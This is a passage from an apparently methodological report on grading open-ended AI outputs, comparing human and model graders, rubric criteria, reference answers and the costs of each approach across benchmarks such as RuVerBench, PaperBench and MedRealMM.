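Other disagreements come from the wording of the criterion. Rereading an answer won't settle whether it covers the fact about coastal slave forts if the criterion doesn't specify whether mentioning the coast is enough. Someone has to rewrite the criterion and then measure agreement again on new outputs.

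Dropping a criterion is a last resort, for when no rewording can make it decidable. It is also an easy way to improve agreement statistics, at the expense of criteria that test a report's judgment. In the *Autorubric* comparison, the two model graders disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts on criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 21.5% of all verdicts. Publishing how many criteria were dropped, and why, lets readers see whether agreement improved because criteria were removed.

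Keeping both views is right when annotators understand the criterion, have read the same evidence and still disagree. Historians, for example, could reasonably disagree about whether an answer on African rulers must mention the lasting harm to Africa. A majority vote hides such splits, because a vote of two to one produces the same label as a vote of three to none. In the data from Lv and colleagues, about two in five pairs had a split vote. Storing the individual votes takes no extra work, and it lets an evaluator who later tests a model grader accept either verdict on the items that divided annotators. If the output must pass or fail, the person responsible for the guideline still has to choose a standard, but the stored votes show how many annotators would have chosen differently.

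## Using a model as the grader

An evaluator with stored human verdicts can check whether a language model gives the same ones. The best models now judge whether an output meets a single, well-written criterion about as well as many people do. Breaking a rubric into narrow criteria doesn't necessarily make the final grade more accurate. That depends on who writes the criteria and on whether the experts' own grade is a count of facts or an overall impression.

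### Judging one criterion at a time

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* also tested 18 models as graders on the RuVerBench reports and coding logs. The models graded one criterion per call as pass or fail. The table shows their balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
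| In-house annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The two human groups averaged 94.5 on reports and 90.5 on logs, so the best model matched them on reports and fell about a point short on logs. The hired annotators, however, scored 94.8 on logs, well above that average, while no model reached 90.

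The comparison also favours people, because their verdicts became the final labels wherever the two groups agreed. If both groups made the same mistake, it counted as the right answer, and a model that avoided it lost credit.

Logs are harder to grade partly because they are about seven times as long as the reports, and the evidence may be spread across several tool calls that are far apart. The kind of criterion also matters. On reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format criteria but only 86.4 on reasoning criteria. The models tested were leading ones in spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

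### What model graders get wrong

The researchers read the leading models' errors and described two common kinds. In one, the grader treats meeting part of a requirement as meeting all of it. For example, one criterion required a table row to give a study's title, a particular statistical test and industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed the report because the row listed the market, the period and the main conclusion.

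In other cases, the grader adds its own requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described GitHub's filters for code matching public code, because the answer did not call them a necessary safeguard.

Clearer wording would prevent some but not all of these errors. One criterion plainly required an agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English because the user had written in English.

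Models also differ in strictness, and the same model's strictness can vary by task. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as mandatory in coding logs but accepted near misses in reports, so an evaluator needs to measure strictness separately for each kind of output.

If different models made different mistakes, a panel of them could correct many errors. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on logs. The researchers call this surprisingly low, but it is still well above chance. If the figures are the share of two models' combined errors that both made, each model repeated roughly 28% of another's errors on reports and 34% on logs. Independent graders with the same accuracy would have repeated only about 7% and 13%.

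*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same tendency on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. When Jev Noul, a specialised grading model, made an error, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Adding a related model as a fourth grader never helped significantly. A mixed panel is still worth trying, but agreement among its members is weaker evidence than it appears.

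### Several criteria per call, or several votes

Sending a long log to the model once for every criterion is slow, so evaluators often put several criteria in one call. RuVerBench tested this with six models on a fifth of the items. On reports, batches of two to four criteria changed scores by −6.5 to +2.3 points. On logs, every model did worse with four or five criteria per call. With five, Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4.

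The exact losses on logs are unreliable. Only 17% of the coding criteria were unmet in the full set, so this smaller sample probably had about 30 unmet ones. These account for half of the balanced accuracy score, so changing the verdict on one of them can move the score by about two points. But the losses are too large and consistent to be sampling error, so it seems wise to grade one criterion per call when the output is very long.

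Repeated votes by the same model help less than one might hope. If a grader gives the right verdict on an item with probability p, a majority of three is right with this probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Voting raises accuracy on that item from 90% to 97.2% when p = 0.9, but lowers it from 10% to 2.8% when p = 0.1.

Five votes raised scores by at most 4.3 points on logs and 1.1 points on reports. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gained 0.6 points on logs with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. It was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the criteria. On those criteria, a single vote was correct 10.5% of the time, but the majority of all nine votes was never correct. The researchers suggest starting with three to five votes.

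### Whole rubrics against smaller pieces

RuVerBench measures whether a grader gets each criterion right. Dev and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, tested whether a grader that starts with an expert's rubric comes closer to the expert's score by applying it whole or in pieces. They used four sets of expert-graded outputs:

- PERSUADE, 235 school essays scored from 1 to 6
- HarmBench, 596 replies to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3
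- BioTAQ, 48 answers about biology, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items
- TwistDNA, 70 logs of agents trying to order DNA, scored from 0 to 6

The simplest method was a single call with the whole rubric. In another, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail before grading, and a third used a program called DSPy to tune the instructions on synthetic examples. For the essays and HarmBench, OpenAI's o4-mini was also used to split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. For the biology answers and DNA logs, another method made one call per item and added up the passes.

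The graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All five are old, and none uses extended reasoning before answering. The table gives the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

| Outputs and way of splitting | GPT-4.1, whole | GPT-4.1, split | Haiku, whole | Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, sub-criteria by o4-mini | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
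| PERSUADE, sub-criteria by o4-mini | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| BioTAQ, one call per item | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| TwistDNA, one call per item | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's scores were off by about 0.3 points out of 3 with the whole rubric and 0.7 with the sub-criteria. Every other model also did better with the whole rubric, on both HarmBench and the essays. For GPT-4.1, the difference on the essays was negligible.

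Rewriting the rubric was even worse on HarmBench, raising GPT-4.1's error to 0.436, but made little difference on essays (0.131). With DSPy, GPT-4.1's error was 0.469 on HarmBench and 0.202 on essays. With the whole rubric, GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts' essay scores than three non-experts did, with an error of 0.134 compared with 0.159.

The problem with the sub-criteria may come partly from how Dev and colleagues weighted them. They fitted the weights to 85 synthetic examples and suspect that the weights matched those examples too closely. With sub-criteria of the kind used in the main test, GPT-4o mini had an error of 0.109 on synthetic essays and 0.167 on the real ones.

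The HarmBench target also seems poorly suited to being split into sub-criteria. Three experts each judged whether a reply carried out the harmful request, and their score is the sum of those judgments. A reply that refuses but discusses the subject should get zero from all three. Nine weighted sub-criteria could plausibly give it points for relevance or detail and place it in the middle of the scale.

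On the biology answers, the whole rubric already contained the experts' list of items, so this part of the study compared one call for the list with one call per item. The three smaller models did better with separate calls, and the two larger ones did slightly worse. With 48 answers, only Haiku's improvement is clearly more than noise. Dev and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that small models struggle to handle many requirements at once. Three of the nine people grading tweets had reported the same difficulty.

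The results on the DNA logs are harder to explain, because separate calls gave a higher error for all five models, while RuVerBench found separate calls safer on long logs. Dev and colleagues have not published the rubric because of its sensitive content, so outsiders can't check whether its items make sense in isolation. The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty that comes from having only 70 logs.

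### Why other studies favour criteria

All the RAND graders started with a rubric written by people, so the study tested whether to break up a good rubric, and its result is no evidence against having criteria. It is therefore compatible with *RubricBench*, in which every model graded much better with human criteria than with its own. The two studies also largely agree on criteria written by models, since GPT-5.1 gained little from its own criteria in *RubricBench*.

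The graders were also trying to match different kinds of scores. An expert scores a biology answer by counting the required items it contains, so a grader that judges every item correctly will reach the correct score. An essay score is an overall judgment, so a grader could judge every sub-criterion correctly and still arrive at a different total. In the *DRBench Pro* study, too, a simple count of criteria met matched the experts' overall ratings only moderately well.

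In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues studied when a model-written checklist is worth using. GPT-4o used six methods to write checklists of yes-or-no questions for each task. Eight models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones, then graded with and without the checklists. Each model graded every item ten times, and in one version of the test it used the checklist only when its first ten grades were inconsistent.

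In one task, the grader picked the better response in each of 885 pairs. Selective use of checklists made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of grader and checklist method. For six of the eight models, grading without any checklist gave the worst result. In the other task, the grader scored 250 responses from 1 to 5, and selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations.

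The human scores in the second task were a poor target. The correlation between the experts' ratings was only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones, whereas human annotators agreed more than 90% of the time on the pairs. A checklist can't do much to help a grader match scores that people disagree on.

Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time to see which ones moved a small model's scores away from the human grades. In the checklists that had made the model's scores worse, about 40% of the items had this effect. The researchers read a sample of these harmful items and judged more than 85% of them usable, and 77% of the usable ones matched requirements that people had written.

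A sound criterion can lower agreement with an expert's overall score. If a task limits a recommendation letter to 250 words, an expert who likes the letter may not count them, and a criterion that checks the limit may fail a letter that the expert rated highly. Before faulting the criterion, the evaluator has to decide whether the aim is to predict experts' impressions or to determine whether the output meets the requirements.

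### Letting a model write the facts

TREC's nugget lists suit a model grader well because the target is a list of facts. Pradeep and colleagues tested how much of the work GPT-4o could do for the 2024 evaluation. To write a list, GPT-4o read the relevant passages in turn and updated a draft of at most 30 facts. It then labelled each fact vital or okay, and a program kept the top 20. To grade an answer, GPT-4o took up to ten facts at a time and decided whether the answer covered each one fully, partly or not at all.

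NIST assessors graded 45 sets of system answers by hand for comparison. On 36 questions they edited a list that GPT-4o had drafted, and on 20 they wrote the list themselves. Pradeep and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. (If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ) ÷ 2.)

When GPT-4o both wrote and matched the facts, it ranked about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order as the ranking from the edited lists (τ = 0.887). Agreement with the ranking from the lists written entirely by people was 86% of pairs (τ = 0.727).

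Part of this drop comes from having fewer questions, since τ was 0.826 on a sample of 20 questions with edited lists. The rest may have occurred because GPT-4o's drafts influenced the people who edited them, a risk that Dietz and *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* both warn about. If so, 0.887 partly measures GPT-4o's agreement with itself.

Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. The average τ within one question was 0.490 against the edited lists, meaning that the two gradings put a pair of systems' answers in the same order only about 75% of the time. The average rose to 0.662, or 83%, when people supplied the facts and GPT-4o only matched them to the answers. As with the error counts from Song and colleagues, the ranking of systems is more reliable than the grade of any one answer. No second assessor graded the same answers, so it isn't known how much two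 people would have disagreed.

Pradeep and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is somewhat stricter than the assessors. That depends on how one counts partial coverage:

| Verdicts on the edited lists | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fully covered | 35.6% | 27.2% |
| Partly covered | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Not covered | 57.9% | 54.1% |

TREC's main score gives no credit for partial coverage, and under that rule GPT-4o is stricter than the assessors. If "partly" counted as a pass, GPT-4o would be slightly more lenient, passing 45.9% of the facts to the assessors' 42.2%. The pattern is the same on the lists that people wrote themselves. An evaluator who wants pass/fail verdicts should ask for them directly, or at least use a sample graded by people to check how to count "partly".

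### Correcting for a strict grader

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, gives a clearer example of a strict grader. Human raters and a model grader judged the same GPT-4o answers and agreed on 88.3% of them. In 10.8% of cases the grader failed an answer that people accepted, and in only 0.9% it passed one that people rejected. It tended to reject answers that were right but not specific enough. As a result, GPT-4o scored 62.1% with the model grader and 72.0% with people.

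If the evaluator has measured both kinds of error on a sample, the pass rate for a larger set can be corrected:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of bad answers that the grader passes and b is the share of good answers that it fails. In the legal sample, a is 0.9 ÷ 28.0, or 3.2%, and b is 10.8 ÷ 72.0, or 15%. If this grader passed 50% of another model's answers, that model's corrected pass rate would be (0.50 − 0.032) ÷ 0.818, or about 57%.

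The correction assumes that each of the grader's two error rates stays the same on the new answers. That assumption is risky if the new model writes in a different style, for instance by giving more detail. The correction also doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, so it doesn't help judge a single output.

### Giving the grader a reference answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a reference answer helps a model grade responses, and whether it matters who wrote the reference. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three people graded each response, counting it as wrong if it contained any error. Five of the models then graded the responses without a reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with one written or corrected by people.

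The table shows agreement with the human verdicts for three of the graders, where 1 is perfect.

| Grader and questions | No reference | Its own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, those it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all questions | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, those it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4, all questions | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
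| Phi-4, those it got wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

A model that can't answer a question is a poor judge of other answers to it. Giving it a reference it wrote itself helps little, because the reference usually contains the same mistake. In the MT-Bench test, 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero because of a dropped minus sign. The area is 3, so a grader that followed the reference would fail every correct answer.

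Even the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people better when given human-written references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones. For hard questions, paying an expert to write the answer can therefore be more useful than paying for a stronger grader. The advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the human graders saw the same references, so any error in them would have affected the human and model grades alike. All the models are also old, and current ones would get far fewer of these questions wrong, but the problem should reappear wherever the questions are too hard for the grader.

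Krumdick and colleagues chose questions with one right answer and left out tasks such as writing a travel blog. The later study *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) looked at both kinds. On 500 pairs of answers, a grader had a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with a reference answer, 0.852 with background knowledge for the question, and 0.645 with neither. Some of the reference answer's lead is automatic, because a correct answer to a question with one right answer repeats the reference.

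Summaries are different because a text can have many good ones. With a reference summary, the grader seemed to mark more correct sentences as wrong. The study concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. The evidence for the benefit is good, but the evidence for the harm comes from 310 summaries, and the increase in these errors was statistically significant under one scoring method (p = 0.047) but not the other (p = 0.133).

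A reference can still be useful for open-ended work if the grader also has criteria. *L2-Bench* (2026) tests models on second-language teaching tasks and compares model graders with people criterion by criterion. The setup that came closest to the human verdicts gave DeepSeek V3.2 an expert's reference answer, and reached 91.1% accuracy and a kappa of 0.746. Those figures are probably a little high, because this was the best of several setups tried on only 48 tasks. The approach still makes sense, because the criteria specify what the output must do and the reference shows one way of doing it. The grader's instructions should describe the reference as only an example, as Sharma and colleagues did with the examples in their criteria.

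A grader may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and told the graders to judge by the reference they were given, but the graders often relied on their own knowledge instead. That could help if the reference is out of date, like the one that still names China as the most populous country, but it does harm when the reference is newer than the grader's training data or records a fact that only the experts know. An evaluator can test for this by changing a few references and checking whether the verdicts change.

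## What each approach costs

Grading open-ended outputs has two main costs. Writing the reference is a cost per task, and it stays the same whether the evaluator grades one output or a thousand. Verdicts are a cost per output, because someone has to check each new output against every criterion:

total = writing + outputs × criteria × time per verdict

The formula works in hours or in money. The published figures are rough, and some combine several kinds of work, so the results below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

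### Writing the reference

Sharma and colleagues report spending more than 2,800 hours of human labour on 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per prompt and just over an hour per criterion. This includes inventing the prompts and two rounds of review, so an evaluator who already has a task should need less time.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Two research engineers drafted the rubric for each paper, colleagues reviewed it several times, and one of the paper's authors corrected it. Each rubric took weeks and "many tens of hours" of labour. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help, and had trouble training other people to write rubrics of the same quality.

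These rubrics average 416 pass/fail criteria per paper. If "many tens" means 50 to 100 hours, each criterion took 7 to 14 minutes. Repetition among the criteria probably explains part of the difference from Sharma's hour. One paper has 1,963 criteria, 1,815 of which check whether a particular step ran.

*LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal work, paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50 per task for a reference answer and a rubric. Three experts worked on each task, so a task with about 19 criteria cost $132 to $221. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes per rubric. At $100 an hour, each rubric cost about $29.50. The clinicians worked from existing cases, and the study separately counts the work of building those cases, which is one reason 17.7 minutes is so far below 28 hours.

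A reference meant to include every acceptable answer can take much longer to produce. The HyTER annotators needed 4 to 7.5 hours for the translations of a single sentence.

### Verdicts from people

Labelling the 2,458 items in RuVerBench took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes each. The researchers value this work at $24,500, about $10 an item, using a US reference rate of $49 an hour for skilled technical annotation. They do not say what they paid. The 12 minutes cover two independent verdicts and any adjudication, so one person's verdict probably took 6 minutes or less.

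The cost of an hour of grading depends heavily on who does it. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 head-to-head preferences on legal work in 242 hours. It values its partner firms' time at $1,000 an hour and other annotators' time at $125 an hour, for a total of $48,500. Those figures imply that the partner firms supplied about 21 hours, which is less than a tenth of the time but over 40% of the total value. At the partner firms' rate, a 12-minute verdict costs $200.

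### One hundred outputs on one task

Suppose an evaluator wants people to grade 100 reports on the same question, using either a typical rubric of 26 criteria or a single check. The writing times come from Sharma and colleagues, and the figure of 12 minutes per verdict comes from RuVerBench. The two projects used different annotators, so the totals are only illustrative.

- **Rubric:** 28 hours + 100 × 26 × 12 minutes = 28 + 520, or roughly 550 hours.
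- **Single check:** 1 hour + 100 × 1 × 12 minutes = 1 + 20, or roughly 21 hours.

Writing is 5% of the total in both cases, but its share is larger when there are few outputs to grade. Grading one report against the whole rubric takes 5.2 hours, so an evaluator who grades five or fewer reports spends more time writing the rubric than using it.

If each criterion gets only one verdict, the totals fall by half, to about 290 and 11 hours, but agreement between graders can't be measured.

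The formula probably overstates the cost of the long rubric because it treats each verdict as if the grader had to read the report again. Someone who has just read a report can check a second criterion faster than the first. In their cost comparison, Starace and colleagues assume that an expert takes 12 hours to grade one attempt, or under 2 minutes per criterion, though elsewhere they put the grading time at tens of hours. Dev and colleagues recruited non-experts, who took about 5 minutes to grade each biology answer against up to 22 required items.

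A better formula therefore separates the reading:

total = writing + outputs × (reading + criteria × time per verdict)

If a grader spends 10 of the 12 minutes reading and 2 reaching a verdict, the single check still takes 21 hours, but the rubric takes about 130, which is six times as long rather than 26. I would trust this estimate more for long outputs, though nobody seems to have measured how graders divide their time.

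### A model as the grader

Huang and colleagues paid $629.11 in model fees to grade the 2,304 reports in *DRBench Pro*, or about 27 cents per report, with about 306 criteria each. A report with 26 criteria should cost less, so the table below uses 27 cents as an upper limit. It shows costs for the same 100 reports, with all human time valued at $49 an hour.

| Grader and reference | Writing | Grading | Total |
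|---|---|---|---|
| People, 26 criteria | $1,370 | $26,000 | $27,370 |
| People, one check | $53 | $1,000 | $1,053 |
| Model, 26 criteria | $1,370 | up to $27 | up to $1,397 |
| Model, one check | $53 | up to $27 | up to $80 |

Writing the criteria accounts for 5% of the rubric's cost with human graders and at least 98% with a model grader. Grading another hundred reports would add $26,000 with human graders and $27 with the model. The 25 extra criteria still cost about $1,300 to write, but the evaluator pays that once.

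Dev and colleagues found a similar gap. A non-expert took five hours to grade 47 essays, which cost $300 at $60 an hour, while GPT-4.1 did it in 10 seconds for 19 cents. For the 48 biology answers, the figures were $240 and 16 cents. The model was about 1,500 times cheaper in both cases. At crowd-work rates of about $16 an hour, it would still be about 400 times cheaper. (The RAND appendix says 726 times for the essays, but its own prices give 420.)

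Model grading can cost much more than this. In *PaperBench*, OpenAI's o3-mini cost $66 per attempt, or about 16 cents per criterion, compared with less than a tenth of a cent in *DRBench Pro*. The grader made a separate call for each criterion and received the research paper and the relevant files every time, so it processed around 50 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. The $66 is still far below the $1,200 that Starace and colleagues assume for an expert. Using o1 instead cost $830 per attempt, and its grades agreed with the human grades about as well as o3-mini's did.

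Putting several criteria in one call reduces cost by less than it reduces the number of calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate calls meant 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as grading the whole rubric at once. The saving looks too small to justify batching on long coding logs, where batching made graders much less accurate.

If a model also writes the criteria, writing them costs almost nothing. OpenAI's o3 wrote the clinical rubrics for about 2 cents each. The 144 tasks in *DRBench Pro* cost $1,611, or about $11 each, mostly for mapping links between Wikipedia pages. That total covers only the tasks the team kept. They mapped 240 topics and used 48, so the full cost was probably several times higher.

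The cost then depends on the number of outputs again. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) uses one rubric per task and one judgment per output. For a typical task, generating the rubric cost about 25 cents and judging 15 submissions cost 8.4 cents, so judging would cost more than the rubric beyond about 45 submissions. The provider charged a tenth of the normal price for text the model had already processed. Without that discount, the rubric would have cost $1.16.

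### Costs outside the formula

**Checking the grader.** The RAND comparison assumes that expert grades already exist. Without them, collecting 200 human verdicts to test a model grader would cost about $2,000 at the RuVerBench rate, more than writing the 26-criterion rubric. One sample of verdicts can be used for many tasks of the same kind, but each new grader has to be tested separately.

**Revising and discarding.** For *OfficeTown* (2026), a test of office work, 71 experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria. They made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about one for every eight. The final test has 406 tasks, so the developers paid to review about 2.6 tasks for each one they kept. The developers later adapted tasks and criteria without further human review, which saves money but means the experts never approved the final wording.

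**Regrading.** At the *OfficeTown* rate, about three criteria in a rubric of 26 would need work. If the evaluator notices only after people have graded 100 reports, rewriting the three criteria takes about 3 hours and regrading the reports on them takes 60. A model could do the regrading for a few dollars at most. Because the criteria are separate, the verdicts on the other 23 still stand. If graders instead compare the whole output with a model essay, changing that essay puts every grade in doubt.

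**Updating.** If it takes 12 minutes to check whether a criterion is still true, checking all 2,593 criteria in *ResearchRubrics* once would take about 520 hours. Questions with a fixed date need far less checking.

**Adjudication.** The 12-minute rate already includes settling disagreements, but a time estimate based on single verdicts does not. Two graders who agreed as often as the RuVerBench groups would differ on about 250 of the 2,600 verdicts in the worked example. Settling those at 6 minutes each would take 25 hours, in addition to the time needed for the second set of verdicts.

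A cheap check can cost more than it saves if its result leads to a wrong decision. *PaperBench* has a cheaper version that checks only whether the agent's code looks right, without running it, which cuts the grading cost from $66 to about $10. In the full test, one version of OpenAI's o1 agent scored 43.3% on the code criteria, 4.5% on whether the code ran as required, and 0.0% on whether it reproduced the paper's results. Someone who saw only the first figure could conclude that the agent was almost halfway to replicating research. Starace and colleagues describe the cheaper version as a noisy first indication, and o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

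The worked example gives a rough way to weigh this risk. With human graders, the single check saves about $26,000. If it lets through ten bad reports that the full rubric would have caught, it is worth using only when each one does less than about $2,600 of damage. With a model grader, the saving is about $1,300, so the limit falls to about $130 per report, which the cost of an hour or two of a lawyer's time could easily exceed.

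## Which approach suits which kind of output

Comparing the costs of the two approaches only makes sense if both would measure the right thing. Whether they would depends mainly on how much of a good answer the evaluator can write down before seeing any outputs.

| Kind of output | What to fix in advance | Approach | How it typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answer | The answer, its accepted forms and its date | Complete reference | The key is wrong or out of date, or lacks a valid wording |
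| Report on known ground | The facts it must contain | List of facts, plus checks on the report's own claims | The list reflects one person's idea of what matters |
| Advice with several sound options | The user's limits and the facts behind any choice | Criteria for those limits and for the reasoning | The writer's favourite option becomes a requirement |
| Agent's work log | The end state and the few steps that matter in themselves | Narrow checks on both | A good but unexpected route fails, or a claimed action passes |
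| Behaviour that must never occur | The forbidden act | One narrow check with a veto, on many outputs | The act is rare and the sample misses it |
| Creative writing | The brief, such as length and form | Narrow checks for the brief, readers' overall judgment for the rest | A dull text passes every check |

Many outputs belong in more than one row. A doctor's reply to a patient is advice, but it also states facts and must not do harm.

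### Short answers and reports on known ground

A question can be very hard to answer and still easy to grade. If the answer is one name, a complete reference is the right choice, and the effort should go into checking the name, listing its other forms and dating the question.

A report on a well-understood subject needs a list of facts instead. Such lists often accept only one version of a fact that has several. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, avoid this by writing each fact, or "nugget", as a question with a set of accepted answers. For the height of the Statue of Liberty, either "305 feet" or "93 meters" is accepted. Each question also has a rule for whether one accepted answer is enough. One is enough for the height, but a question about which agencies ran the Cassini probe would need all three names.

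A language model writes these questions from relevant documents and merges the duplicates. A trained classifier then picks 20 per topic. Li and colleagues tested the resulting lists on 59 systems that wrote reports from multilingual news for TREC 2025. When the same program matched the facts to the reports, the generated lists and the human-written lists put about 87% of pairs of systems in the same order (τ = 0.734). With the generated lists, the program agreed with a fully manual evaluation on about 75% of pairs, compared with 79% with the human-written lists. Most of the disagreement with the manual evaluation therefore came from the automatic matching, not the generated lists.

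Picking the right 20 facts made a large difference. Keeping the ones that came up most often in the documents gave a τ of 0.541, lower than the 0.591 for picking 20 at random.

The lists are less reliable for a single report. For the Murchison meteorite, only two of the ten human-written questions had a near-equivalent on the generated list, though most of the others dealt with similar subjects. Scores on individual topics also varied widely. This method is suitable for ranking systems over many topics, but not for deciding whether a particular report passes.

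### Advice with several sound options

An evaluator can grade recommendations by listing the requirements any good one must meet, since nobody can list every good recommendation. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for 203 research tasks from everyday life and work, in Chinese and English. Experts wrote 4,014 criteria, and the project took more than 4,500 hours, or about 22 hours per task. The paper treats a criterion tied to a specific example as optional unless the prompt asks for that example.

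Optional criteria still affect the score, however, because it is a weighted sum that includes them. A report that recommends something different but equally good scores slightly lower, unless the optional criterion has a weight of zero. A criterion that accepts any two of seven dishes, like the one described earlier, avoids this.

The rule is also easy to break by accident. Wang and colleagues illustrate their criteria with a user who has a budget of $25 a month and must choose between two subscription plans. One criterion requires the answer to recommend a plan and allows either one, but another requires it to explain how Plan A's lower fee supports the recommendation. An answer that recommended Plan B for a good reason would fail, although Plan B may also be within the budget.

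As with the fact lists, the ranking of systems is more trustworthy than individual verdicts. Experts disagreed on 65 of 402 criteria before discussion (kappa 0.715), and the best model grader matched the final labels 84% of the time. Yet the scores ordered 19 of 21 pairs of systems the same way as a separate human ranking.

An evaluator can also start from one good answer without treating it as the only one. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,620 real consultations, including patients' photographs, from a Chinese internet hospital. The model under test reads the conversation up to a certain point and writes the doctor's next reply. A language model drafts the grading criteria from the case and the physician's actual reply. Physicians then point out what is missing, wrong or too close to that reply, and a model revises the criteria. The grader never sees the original reply.

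In a case of athlete's foot, one draft criterion gave 8 points for explaining how long to continue treatment and giving some advice on daily care. After a physician commented, the model split it into 5 points for the treatment length and 3 for the care advice. The second part accepts any one piece of sound advice, such as keeping the feet dry, disinfecting shoes or not sharing slippers.

The two projects differ on whether asking a question counts as a good answer. At the history-taking stage of a consultation, where a good reply usually asks for missing information, the physicians' replies scored about 70 and every model scored below 50. In the *LIFESEARCH* tests, two systems sometimes asked a question and never wrote the report, because no user was there to reply. Both standards are reasonable for their setting, but the guideline has to specify which one applies, or annotators may fail honest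 requests for information, as sometimes happens with generated criteria.

### Work logs and edited files

For an agent's log, the evaluator can usually specify the end state, for example that the reservation exists, the file opens, or the tests pass. A step needs its own criterion only if it matters in itself, such as asking permission before deleting something. If the criteria require one particular sequence of steps, an agent that finds a better one will fail.

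Many agents finish by editing a file, and there the evaluator also has to check that they changed nothing else. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AnnoBench*, worked this out for a small job, adding a note to a chart. They decided against comparing the result with a single reference chart, because one score would mix up two very different outcomes: a note attached to the wrong bar, and a correct note in another style. Instead, graders give five separate scores from 0 to 3:

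- whether the note points to the right element
- whether its claim is right
- whether readers can see it and tell what it refers to
- whether the original chart is unchanged
- whether the style fits

Suppose the task is to label the smallest bar, whose value is 22. Writing "Smallest (22)" on a taller bar fails the first test, and writing "Smallest (80)" on the correct bar fails the second. A correct label in an oversized bold font loses marks only for style. If the model also redraws the bars at different heights, that lowers the fourth score.

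Two of the researchers graded the charts separately, and their kappa was above 0.93 on every score. Some of this agreement may be automatic, because charts that still fail to render after three retries score zero on everything, and one of the five models never produced a usable chart. Model graders agreed with the researchers much less, especially on charts supplied as plain images.

### Behaviour that must never occur

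When the criterion is a forbidden act, the evaluator needs to define only that act, but has to look for it in many outputs. *MedRealMM* shows why an overall score is not enough. Its criteria include faults with negative weights, such as unsafe recommendations. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the positive criteria than the hospital's physicians but also committed more of the faults, and the physicians scored higher overall.

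The benchmark still uses a weighted sum, so a reply's strengths can offset a dangerous fault. A reply that earns all 40 positive points but contains a fault worth −20 scores 50%, while a harmless reply that earns 16 points scores 40%. An evaluator who wants certain faults to fail a reply regardless of its strengths needs a veto, or at least a separate count of faults like the one Zhou and colleagues also report.

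Zhou and colleagues measure agreement with Gwet's AC1, which stays more stable than kappa when nearly all verdicts are the same. Between GPT-5 and a panel of physicians, AC1 was 0.920 on the negative criteria and 0.768 on the positive ones. When faults are rare, however, AC1 can be high even if two graders seldom catch the same ones. For the two annotators in the earlier example who each failed 5% of the items, kappa was about zero, but AC1 would be 0.89.

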